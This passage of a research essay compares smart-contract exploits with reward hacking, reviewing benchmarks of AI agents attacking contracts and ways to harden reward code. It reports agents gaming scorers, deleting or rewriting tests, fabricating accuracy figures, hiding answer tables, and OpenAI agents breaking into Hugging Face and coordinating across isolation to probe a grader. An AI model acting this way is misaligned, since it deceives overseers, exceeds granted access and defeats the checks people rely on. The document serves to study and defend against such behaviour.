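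One contract had a function meant to estimate a user's rewards. Its author had forgotten the keyword that stops a function from changing records, and each call credited the caller with extra tokens. The other contract collected trading fees for a beneficiary, and if nobody had named one, any caller could name themselves.

Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, so the profit was $218. If a fraction v of contracts has a flaw the agent can exploit, each flaw is worth W on average and a run costs c, the profit per contract is

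vW − c.

Here v was 2 / 2,849, or 0.07%, W was $1,847 and c was $1.22, which gives 8 cents. The researchers found that each new generation of Claude models needed about 22% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) to produce a successful exploit. Because the margin is so thin, if the cost of the whole scan also fell by 22%, the profit would rise from $218 to about $980.

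The test was only a simulation, and in real use the agents would have had competitors. Someone else recovered the money at risk from the first flaw and returned it to its owners before the researchers could arrange a rescue. An attacker exploited the second flaw four days after the agents found it and took about $1,000. Other people were therefore already searching very small contracts, whatever tools they used.

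Gervais and Zhou calculated that if 0.1% of contracts have an exploitable flaw, scanning becomes profitable for an attacker when an exploit is worth $6,000, but for a defender only at $60,000. They assumed that both have the same costs and that the defender earns a bounty of 10% of the money at risk.

### EVMbench and its data

In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench. It uses flaws that human auditors had reported, mostly in public contests, so many of them never led to a theft. The benchmark tests agents separately on finding the flaws in a project's code, repairing them, and draining the money from contracts on an empty test blockchain.

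On the EVMbench benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws in the exploit task and repaired 41.5% in the repair task, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 45.6% in the detection task, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. When Paradigm began work on the benchmark, the best models exploited less than 20% of the critical bugs (Yukseloglu, 2026, *EVMbench*). OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives GPT-5.3-Codex's exploit score as 71.0%, down from 72.2% at launch, and the number of flaws as 117, down from 120.

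OpenAI suggests that agents do best at exploitation because the goal is explicit and they can keep trying until the money is gone. When they audit code, they sometimes stop after finding one problem. Hints helped a lot, raising one model's exploit score from 63% to 96%. The benchmark's developers concluded that finding a flaw is the main obstacle and that exploiting it is comparatively easy.

OpenZeppelin (2026) criticised the test data. The models had probably seen many of the answers in training, because most of the audit reports date from 2024 and 2025 and the models' training data run to between May and August 2025. Cutting off their internet access during the test doesn't remove what they learned earlier. The firm also found four flaws labelled "high severity" that nobody could exploit. One relied on a subtraction wrapping round below zero, which Solidity has prevented by default since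 version 0.8.

An agent that correctly ignores these four loses points. Four flaws out of 120 could change the ranking of two models with similar scores, but they can't explain much of a 72% success rate. OpenZeppelin sells audits and was preparing AI security tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though anyone can check its four examples against the code.

### From 72% to zero

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated the tests with more models and settings in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. Their best detection score, 47.5%, was close to the original, but their exploit scores were lower. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50% on the exploit task, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. That task has only 24 flaws, so each one is worth about four percentage points.

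They then collected 22 real attacks that happened after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested was already on the market. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. But when five agents had six hours for each attack, none of their 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The agents mostly read code and queried balances without settling on a plan, gave up after several failed transactions, or could not put together the flash loans, approvals and trades that the attack required.

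Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CyberChainBench*, took 541 past attacks, also from DeFiHackLabs. They tested exploitation on 200 of them and scored each by the share of the real attacker's profit that the agent managed to take. The best agent, GPT-5.5, averaged 43.7%. The tests differ in several ways:

| Test | What the agent starts with | What counts as success | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
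| SCONE-bench, attacks after training | The contract's source code and a million coins | A gain of at least 0.1 coins | 19 of 34, for three models with eight attempts each |
| EVMbench | Source code and contracts on an empty test blockchain | Draining the contract, with partial credit | 72.2% |
| Peng and colleagues, real attacks | A copy of the blockchain one block before the attack | Any net profit | 0 of 22, for five agents |
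| CyberChainBench | A copy of the blockchain, the type of flaw and the function that contains it | The real attacker's profit, up to 100% | 43.7% on average |

Memory explains only a little of the gap. In CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.9% for exploiting attacks from before its training data ended and 38.8% for later ones. Its detection score fell much further, from 36.3% to 20.9%, probably because recognising a flaw from a published report is easier than remembering a working attack.

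The starting money probably matters more. Agents in SCONE-bench started with a million ETH, worth about 3 billion dollars in January 2026, so they never needed a flash loan. Arranging the money was among the steps where the agents of Peng and colleagues failed. An agent that can write an attack but not finance it could therefore pass SCONE-bench and fail the test used by Peng and colleagues.

Success rates also depend heavily on how many attempts an agent gets. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Allowing eight attempts is reasonable when estimating what an attacker could do, since failures on a private copy use only computing time. The success rate on a single attempt is a better measure of an agent's reliability.

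Even so, if each of the 110 attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that all would fail would be about 1 in 100,000. The attempts were not independent, since some attacks are hard for every agent. A result this uniform could also come from a fault in the test environment, which Peng and colleagues guarded against by choosing only attacks that could be reproduced in isolation. They acknowledge that 22 cases are few and that they ran most agents once. Two of the three researchers have ties to BlockSec, whose customers pay for human auditors.

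The software around the model also matters. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes a specialised system that gives models organised knowledge of past exploits. Its success rate was above 78% with every model tried, including GPT-5.2. In tests by Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 reached at most 37.5% on EVMbench's exploit task. The comparison is loose because EvoPoC's test cases include old and widely discussed attacks, such as the 2023 attack on the token SafeMoon.

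Peng and colleagues say that their result of zero contradicts the view that finding flaws is the main obstacle. That view may still be right for curated flaws, which often take a few calls to exploit, but it is wrong for live services because an attack may involve several contracts that the agent has never seen.

### Agents that exploited the scoring

Agents gamed the scoring in Huang and colleagues' tests. An early version of the exploit task gave 0.3 points for code that merely compiled, and agents collected them by submitting empty contracts. In the repair task, agents added a line that made the flawed function fail every time, which blocked the attacker but also every honest user.

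The researchers removed the points for compiling. They now accept a repair only if the original attack fails and a sample of past legitimate transactions still works. They report that the best agent repaired 23.4% of the contracts under this rule. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the attack in 98.9% of cases, but only 1.1% of its repairs let the legitimate transactions through. A repair can still pass if it breaks uses of the contract that are missing from the sample.

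### Newer models

The zero result in the re-evaluation is for models from February 2026, and models have improved since. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested models on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 exploits from 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, taking 35 million dollars. The next best model took about 20 million dollars.

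Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, using very few contracts. One of the 12 was Truebit, which lost 26 million dollars to a real thief. If Mythos Preview took about as much as the thief did, Truebit accounted for three-quarters of its total. Cheng and colleagues report that the amount models take now doubles every 0.7 months, but that rate depends heavily on which models could exploit Truebit.

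*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined about fifteen security benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model is better at discovering flaws, because companies were also spending far more to find them. It expects the same to hold for the later Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better at exploitation. SCONE-bench is one of the benchmarks, so Epoch AI's estimate is only partly independent of Anthropic's.

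### Did AI find the flaw at Truebit?

In January 2026 an attacker exploited an arithmetic overflow in an almost five-year-old contract belonging to Truebit, a service for checking computations. The attacker created a huge number of Truebit's tokens and exchanged them for 8,535 ETH. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) adds that old contracts from Ribbon Finance, Rari Capital and Yearn had lost money the month before, and that people suspected attackers of using AI to re-examine forgotten code.

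The suspicion is plausible because scanning an old contract costs only a dollar or two, and overflows are among the flaws that agents recognise best. In the re-evaluation, nearly every agent spotted an unchecked multiplication. The suspicion also fits CertiK's finding that more of the contracts attacked in 2026 were over a year old, and the rise in Hacken's count of contract exploits.

But each of these facts has other explanations. An attacker can pick out contracts written before Solidity checked arithmetic by default, sort them by balance and read the richest ones without AI. One person working through such a list would produce the same run of thefts. Bots repeated the Truebit attack, and a security researcher quoted in Protos described them as "fuzzing bots". Fuzzing is older than these agents.

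The best evidence on Truebit itself comes from Cheng and colleagues. Of the Anthropic models they tested, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit the contract, and Anthropic released both after the attack. Its models on sale in January each failed all eight attempts. This makes it less likely that a Claude model carried out the attack on its own. It doesn't rule out another company's model, a specialised system like EvoPoC, or a person who used a model to narrow down which code to examine and did the rest by hand.

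The public ledger records the attacker's transactions but not how the attacker found the flaw, so it can't show whether AI helped. Proof would have to come from an AI company's logs, a seized computer or a confession, and as far as public reports show, nobody has produced any of these for Truebit or the December attacks.

The security researcher storming0x, who had noticed the run of attacks on old contracts, advises projects to retire old code or have it audited again, and users to withdraw their money from it. The advice applies whether people or programs are searching for exploits. Owners often can't repair a vulnerable contract, because only 153 of the 541 attacked contracts in CyberChainBench used a proxy that would have let their owners replace the code.

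## Where does the comparison with learning agents hold, and where does it break?

The agents that Huang and colleagues tested on contract exploits also exploited the test's own scoring. Like contract attackers, they collected a reward that the code allowed but its author never intended. Buterin compared contract thefts with badly specified AI objectives two days after the attack on The DAO. The comparison fits some exploits much better than others, and some differences have narrowed since language models began reading the code that scores them.

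### The case for the comparison

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. This definition covers both human attackers and learning agents. His examples include corporate tax schemes that combine the laws of several countries, and a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner wanted it to stop bumping into furniture. The owner rewarded it for not hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back.

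Smart contracts and reward code both assign a payoff to whatever happens, and a search for high payoffs isn't guided by what the author wanted. The search also tends to end in cases the author never tried, because the author would have fixed any failure they had seen.

Schneier expected AI systems to find hacks first in finance, because its rules suit computers. On his account, an AI needs formal rules, a stated goal and feedback on its progress. The agents in SCONE-bench had all three, because a smart contract supplies exact rules, a balance to increase and a result that anyone can simulate.

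Krakovna and colleagues add that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one misses. A small error in an objective may therefore be harmless until the search improves. Truebit's overflow bug sat in public code for almost five years before anyone exploited it. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that designers usually assume an agent cannot affect the specification. Developers make a similar assumption when they let a lending protocol read its price from a pool in which the borrower can trade.

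### Agreements without unwritten terms

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in ordinary agreements. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, start from the finding that people can almost never write a contract that covers every contingency. They argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, and call errors in them "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Most of the reasons apply to smart contracts too:

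| Why legal contracts are incomplete | Counterpart in a reward function | Example from smart contracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The drafters did not think of every case | Harmful side effects | Lendf.Me's developers did not expect a token transfer to run a stranger's code |
| Covering every case costs too much | Engineering costs | A 2022 review of Balancer left out its mathematical library |
| Nobody can verify the condition | No known method can teach it | An airdrop's code has no way to check whether two accounts belong to one person |
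| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | A proxy lets the owner replace the rules |
| A third party will fill the gaps | A third party will fill the gaps | Arbitrum's Security Council can freeze assets in an emergency |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a job moving boxes across a room. A robot learns the job in an empty room, with a reward for each box, and later knocks over a vase in its path. A person paid per box would walk round the vase, although the agreement doesn't mention vases. Courts, employers and custom add an unwritten term against breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on rules from outside the reward.

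Smart contract developers leave these unwritten terms out on purpose, so their code resembles a reward function more than a legal agreement. Nodes ran Euler's donation function exactly as written, even when the donor could no longer cover their debts. People have sometimes tried to supply the missing terms after an exploit, as prosecutors did over Mango Markets and most Ethereum node operators did over The DAO, but the exploits themselves only had to satisfy the code.

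### Over-optimisation and attack

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable when people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, imagine a regulator who has a goal G but can only observe a measure M, and who therefore selects whatever makes M high. This can fail in four ways:

- Regressional: M is G plus random error, so a high score is partly luck. If G and the error are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a case that scores 4 has an average true value of 2.
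- Extremal: selection reaches conditions in which M and G no longer go together. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in a way that breaks the link. A teacher who simply raises the grades learns nothing more about what the class knows.
- Adversarial: somebody with other goals breaks the link.

Regressional, extremal and causal failures can happen without an opponent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from systems that train one model to score another's answers. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the scoring model may learn to prefer length. Training the other model to raise its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

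The cobra effect is a form of adversarial failure. It is named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which officials paid for dead cobras to reduce the cobra population and people bred cobras to collect the money. In the formal version, the regulator's payment makes the agent want M in addition to its existing goals. The agent then increases M through a cause that the regulator had ignored.

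Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss smart contracts, but most of the exploit classes fit one of their variants:

| Exploits | Closest variant | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farming, as at LooksRare | Adversarial: cobra effect | The project paid for volume, and traders created it by selling to themselves |
| False prices, as at Mango Markets | Adversarial and causal | Buying raised the measured price without making the token worth more |
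| Rounding errors, as at Balancer | Adversarial and extremal | The attacker nearly emptied the pool, where a tiny error became a large one |
| Stale prices, as with LUNA at Venus | Extremal, then adversarial | The market price fell below the lowest price that the feed reported |
| Reentrancy and missing checks, as at The DAO | None | The programmers knew the exact rule and failed to implement it |

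Several classes appear under two labels, which supports a criticism of the scheme. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and depends on agents, while the other variants have statistical definitions. For contracts, it helps to use "adversarial" to describe who caused the failure and the other labels to describe how it happened. The people who borrowed against LUNA at Venus after its price collapsed had not caused the collapse, whereas Balancer's attacker had to create the extreme condition.

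Labels for AI failures have the same ambiguity. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the variants to language-model agents and classes as extremal 2,243 runs in which the agents wrote hollow implementations that passed the verifier. If an agent knew the verifier would accept a hollow implementation, "adversarial" would describe its behaviour better. The choice of label depends on whether one treats the agent as having goals of its own.

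*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional failure is the easiest variant to beat, since a regulator can discount high scores for luck. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning.

The damage from optimisation also depends on the size of the rare errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the strong form tends to appear when the gap between measure and goal has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. Contract code seems to have this property. Nearly every sequence of transactions pays what the developers intended, but a few pay millions too much, and a thorough search finds the worst of these where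 a casual one would miss them.

Farming is the closest match to a badly specified reward. LooksRare paid traders to change their behaviour, whereas a vault pays depositors money it owes them. It paid for trading volume because its code could not detect whether a user was committed, just as a designer rewards something measurable in place of the real aim. No bug fix would have ended the farming, because the same payment attracted both customers and farmers. Farmers could also learn by trial and error, because even a single wash trade earned something.

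### What the payment does to the one who receives it

Contract attackers want money before they see the contract, and they want it just as much after the developers fix the flaw, though they then have no reason to return. Rewards do change a learning agent, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely in future.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a related difference. Human agents arrive with their own goals and need a reason to serve another person's. An AI's goal comes from its designer, so in principle the two agree from the start. Once the reward departs from what the designer wanted, though, the agent does well by its reward at the designer's expense, and the two are in a contest much like the one between a contract's developers and its attackers.

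*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence that the training itself matters. The benchmark gives language-model agents realistic office and programming tasks that contain shortcuts, such as a file with the grader's answers. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then trained mainly on example answers and exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning and exploited them in 13.9%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, and each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

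Learning to exploit one loophole can also change how an agent behaves elsewhere. Thaman summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to exploit its coding tests went on to act deceptively in some other evaluations. A payout may encourage a thief to rob another contract, but it has no comparable effect on the rest of their behaviour.

Thaman also found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks produced more on harder versions. This has no obvious counterpart among contract attackers, who are not attempting a legitimate task that could prove too hard.

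### Loopholes that practice never reaches

The DAO's attacker could study the fund's source code, as Daian describes, whereas the agent that flipped the Lego block could not see its reward code and could only repeat actions that scored well.

This limits the loopholes that such an agent can find. Suppose it takes an exploit with probability p and behaves honestly otherwise, for rewards of h and r. Under the simplest training rule, known as a policy gradient, an update raises the agent's tendency to exploit (the logarithm of its odds) by an average amount proportional to

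p(1 − p)(h − r).

If the exploit pays 10 and honest work pays 1, the product is 0.81 when p is 10%. Now suppose the exploit takes five steps, each with one right choice out of 100. An agent choosing at random completes it with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so the product is about a billionth. In a million practice runs, the chance that the agent completes the exploit even once is about 1 in 10,000.

Such an agent therefore mostly finds loopholes that give some reward for partial success. Tilting a block partway, for example, raises its bottom face. The attack on The DAO paid nothing until the attacker had proposed a split, waited seven days and called the function from a specially written contract. A person can plan that sequence without receiving any reward along the way, so an agent's failure to find a loophole through trial and error is weak evidence that reward code is sound.

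### Many strangers and one policy

Anyone can attack a contract. If 20,000 strangers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 86%. The contract's safety therefore depends on the most capable person willing to exploit it. Strangers also bring different knowledge, while repeated attempts by one policy (the rule a trained agent uses to choose its actions) are similar and may all miss the same flaw.

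An attacker who finds a loophole in a smart contract keeps the method secret, at least until the transaction is public. In training, by contrast, a loophole found in one run changes the policy that every later run uses, so a single lucky attempt can become common behaviour.

There is evidence that most people would leave a loophole alone. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares models with people who did the same kind of task. METR paid these people more for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. A few had cheated more simply, for example by starting their clocks late. A contract can still lose everything to one dishonest user among thousands, whereas every copy of a model that a company runs has the same disposition.

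DeFi also involves many interacting agents. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes how agents can trigger each other's over-optimisation failures by accident or exploit them deliberately. Some DeFi participants profit by correcting errors, such as arbitrageurs who restore a distorted price. Training on a reward usually has no such participant unless the designers add one.

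### What a repair undoes

Losses from a smart contract exploit are often permanent. When an agent exploits its reward in a simulator, the designers lose only computing time, and they can correct the code and start again from an earlier copy of the agent.

That works only if they notice. Otherwise the agent leaves training with the habit, and correcting the reward code does not remove it. METR's tests, for example, score models but do not train them. METR takes the cheating it observed as evidence of something the models had learned earlier, in training that resembled the tests. On one task, it tried four additions to the instructions for OpenAI's o3, including requests not to cheat. They had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most of its runs.

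Closing holes helps with learning agents, as it does with smart contracts. When Thaman hardened the test environment, the exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. But the models were the same as before, so they could still exploit holes in another environment. Contract developers don't face this problem in the same form, because once they close a hole, no attacker can use it, whatever that attacker has learned.

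### Agents that read their graders

Attackers read a contract's code while learning agents sample outcomes, and this is the difference that has shrunk most. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said its results were unlikely to include adversarial failure, because its models were too weak to manipulate their scoring on purpose, but warned that later models might be able to. By 2025, METR had seen o3 replace a test of whether two answers matched with one that always succeeded. In another case, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed and returned it as its own.

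o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, which implies at least 30%. On the second set it could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may have put the idea in front of the model. It also notes that those tasks may have been harder and that they ran with different supporting software, so visibility may not explain the whole gap.

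Thaman describes a DeepSeek-R1-Zero run that closely resembles a contract exploit. The task was to train a small model and report its accuracy. The agent read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed every automated check, and only a separate calculation on hidden data exposed it. The agent did not need to have found the trick by chance earlier in that task.

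Some learning agents can now also recognise when a plan goes against the user's intention. Schneier wrote in 2021 that an AI does not understand cheating and would break the spirit of a rule without realising it. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. Models that exploit their scoring today therefore sometimes have information that older game-playing agents lacked, which makes them more like The DAO's attacker, who could hardly have believed that the fund was meant to pay out one share thirty times.

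These habits now affect how people measure the models. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure. As with a contract's ledger, the score alone doesn't show which successes were legitimate.

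The clearest case of agents studying their scorer came a month later, in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The Decoder reported an early account in which they wanted the test's solutions. METR then examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they could not have passed honestly.

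The incident also makes the difference between a crowd of attackers and a single policy less sharp. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own task in experiments so that others could learn from the results. Rival thieves have little reason to do this, because the first to succeed may empty the contract. Agents taking a test can gain by sharing a method, because one agent's pass leaves just as much for the next.

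But these agents still knew less about their scorer than an attacker knows about a contract. They had read a paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would check how they had reached each answer. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not included that check, so much of the agents' effort went into defeating a check that did not exist. METR's data was missing a small part of the activity, and there was so much material that METR relied heavily on AI agents of its own, which it calls often unreliable, to read it.

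## What does the record suggest for people who write reward code?

People who write reward code could easily adopt habits that contract developers learned from large losses. But thieves and trained policies differ, so these lessons are only suggestions until somebody tests them on learning agents. Researchers tested some of them in 2025 and 2026.

### How often scoring code is wrong

The best-studied scoring code belongs to SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of the bug, changes the code and succeeds if hidden tests pass. Developers also train models on tasks of this kind and reward them for passing.

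OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious faults, and most of the faulty ones had tests that rejected correct answers. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the whole set, and the share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

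OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. It lists four kinds of fault. The one most like a contract exploit is a test that checks too little, so that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

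In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared how each patch and the correct fix behaved when run. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the fix. With the newer Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%, or 32% if the attacker could not see part of the correct fix. A patch can differ harmlessly, though, and the share of tasks where Sonnet 5.5's patches differed on an input described in the bug report was only 21.8%.

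These rates measure how often an attacker could fool the tests, and models in ordinary use exploit the tests less often. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, Rajan's attacker fooled the tests in 9 of 112 tasks, but he confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that leading models had submitted and the tests had passed. He also found that 6.9% of 873 patches from examples that developers had used to train a coding model were wrong fixes, though this figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which reviews he counted. He used models to make all of these judgements.

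Cheating also makes scores hard to interpret. METR (2026) estimates GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours if attempts that involved cheating are left out. The last estimate has a wide plausible range, 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out those attempts leaves several of the longest tasks with no data. METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

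### A reward that rises when tests disappear

Suppose a project has ten tests, and four fail because of a bug. A designer wants an agent to fix the bug and writes:

```python
def reward(results):
    return results.passed / results.collected
```

The reward starts at 6/10. If the agent deletes the four failing tests, the test program collects only six, and the reward rises to 6/6. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that the agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases before the developers added defences.

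The designer can close the loopholes one at a time:

| Change to the scoring | What it blocks | What still works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Divide by ten, whatever the test program collects | Deleting tests: the reward stays at 6/10 | Adding four tests that always pass, for 10/10 |
| 2. Count only the ten original tests, by name | Adding tests | Rewriting the four failing tests so that they always pass |
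| 3. Restore the original test files before grading | Editing the tests | Changing the settings of the program that runs them |
| 4. Copy only the repaired source files into a fresh sandbox (an isolated computer) and run the tests there | Changing the settings | Submitted code that interferes with the tests while they run |
| 5. Run the submitted code as a separate program and compare its output from outside | Interfering with the comparison | Storing the right answers for the tested inputs |
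| 6. Generate new inputs for every grading | Storing answers | Code that is wrong only on inputs the generator never produces |

Agents or deliberate attackers have used most of these tricks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists coding agents that changed test settings, changed the tests or fitted their code to the visible tests. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) explains that step 3 isn't enough on SWE-bench because the evaluator resets the listed test files but accepts results that the agent's other files can affect.

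One task in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows why step 5 matters. The researchers moved the grading to a fresh sandbox, and an attacking model replaced the answer-comparison function with one that did nothing. After a repair, it found a way to overwrite the new comparison function too. Later it made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests and exited early.

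For step 6, the best example comes from *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training language-model agents to work in teams. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. An agent used an existing compiler in the sandbox to work out the answers for the public test programs, then stored them in a table. The environment changed variable names and spacing before grading to catch such tables, but the agent had already removed both from its entries, and its table matched all 518 altered programs. Rewriting the programs more thoroughly made the table miss 98.6% of them.

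The designer has still left one mistake in place. An agent that does nothing earns 0.6, because six tests passed before it started. SWE-bench avoids this by separating the tests that a correct fix should turn from failing to passing from those that should keep passing:

```python
def reward(outcomes):
    if any(outcomes.get(t) != "passed" for t in MUST_KEEP):
        return 0.0
    fixed = sum(outcomes.get(t) == "passed" for t in MUST_FIX)
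    return fixed / len(MUST_FIX)
```

Here `MUST_KEEP` names the six tests and `MUST_FIX` names the other four. A program outside the sandbox records the outcomes. Doing nothing now earns 0, and so does deleting the four tests, because a missing result does not count as a pass.

That last rule gives an honest attempt zero if the sandbox crashes for unrelated reasons, because every result is then missing. *Avalon-M1* warns that these false zeros correlate with particular behaviours and so bias learning. For example, if thorough solutions use more memory and crash more often, training will discourage thoroughness. But if the designer throws out crashed attempts, an agent could crash the grader on purpose to avoid a bad score. *Avalon-M1* reports rejecting one safeguard for this reason. The designer probably has to discard only attempts whose crashes the agent could not have caused.

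### Inputs the agent can change or read

A lender is unsafe when an attacker can distort the price it uses for less money than the resulting loan brings in. Reward code has a similar weakness when faking an input takes less effort than doing the task. For example, an agent can delete a test with one command when fixing the bug might take hours. Most rewards don't penalize the agent for effort, so the gap is often greater than in finance, where moving a price costs money.

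Avalon-M1's developers assumed that agents would change anything they could. The agents had almost complete control of the sandbox, so the developers kept correct answers outside it and added hidden tests only at grading. They also compared the sandbox's files with a list made at the start. An agent can reset a file's last-modified time, but in that sandbox it couldn't reset a second timestamp that the system keeps.

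Zeng and colleagues measured how much such separation helps. On tasks that reward faster code for graphics processors, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of its attempts to cheat, and in 3.1% after the researchers moved grading and timing out of its reach. But when Opus 5 could read the scoring code, it still succeeded in 92.5% of attempts. Separation protects the inputs to a check, but it doesn't help if the check itself is wrong. Thaman found that protecting the boundary around the evaluation cut exploits by 41.5%, more than any other single measure.

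Agents can also exploit information that they can read but not change. The developers of Avalon-M1 repaired 114 environments, 60 of which had revealed some form of the answer, often in error messages or feedback. A few environments included the project's later history, which contained the fix. Isolation can't remove what a model remembers from its earlier training. In a cricket-betting task, the agents' bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57.5% implied by the market's odds, which may mean that the model remembered some results.

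Designers can also make faking less rewarding by running a stronger, more resource-intensive second check on some of the answers. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the designer runs the stronger check on a fraction q of the passes. If a caught fake earns 0, faking still earns 1 − q on average, which is more than an honest failure earns unless the designer checks every pass. If a caught fake earns −1, faking earns 1 − 2q, so checking half of the passes removes the gain.

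*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) derives the same penalty for a training method that compares each answer with the average of its group. Take two fakes that pass and two honest answers that fail:

| Reward for a caught fake | Rewards in the group | Average | Fakes against the average | Honest failures against the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No stronger check | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
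| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The model learns nothing from the group if the reward is 0, while a reward of −1 discourages faking exactly as strongly as training would have encouraged it. With −1, a stronger check that is mistaken would penalise honest answers just as strongly.

### Invariants, caps and terms that interact

Euler's donation function broke a rule that its developers had written down but never tested. A useful rule for reward code is that worthless strategies, such as an empty answer, a constant answer or an immediate exit, must earn about nothing, and a designer can write a test for each one. Avalon-M1's developers adopted such tests after finding 16 environments in which a constant or trivial answer earned a large part of the score. In one environment, the correct result in 93% of the visible cases was to reject a graphics program.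 Drivers that rejected every program got the top three scores, between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest attempt scored 0.37.

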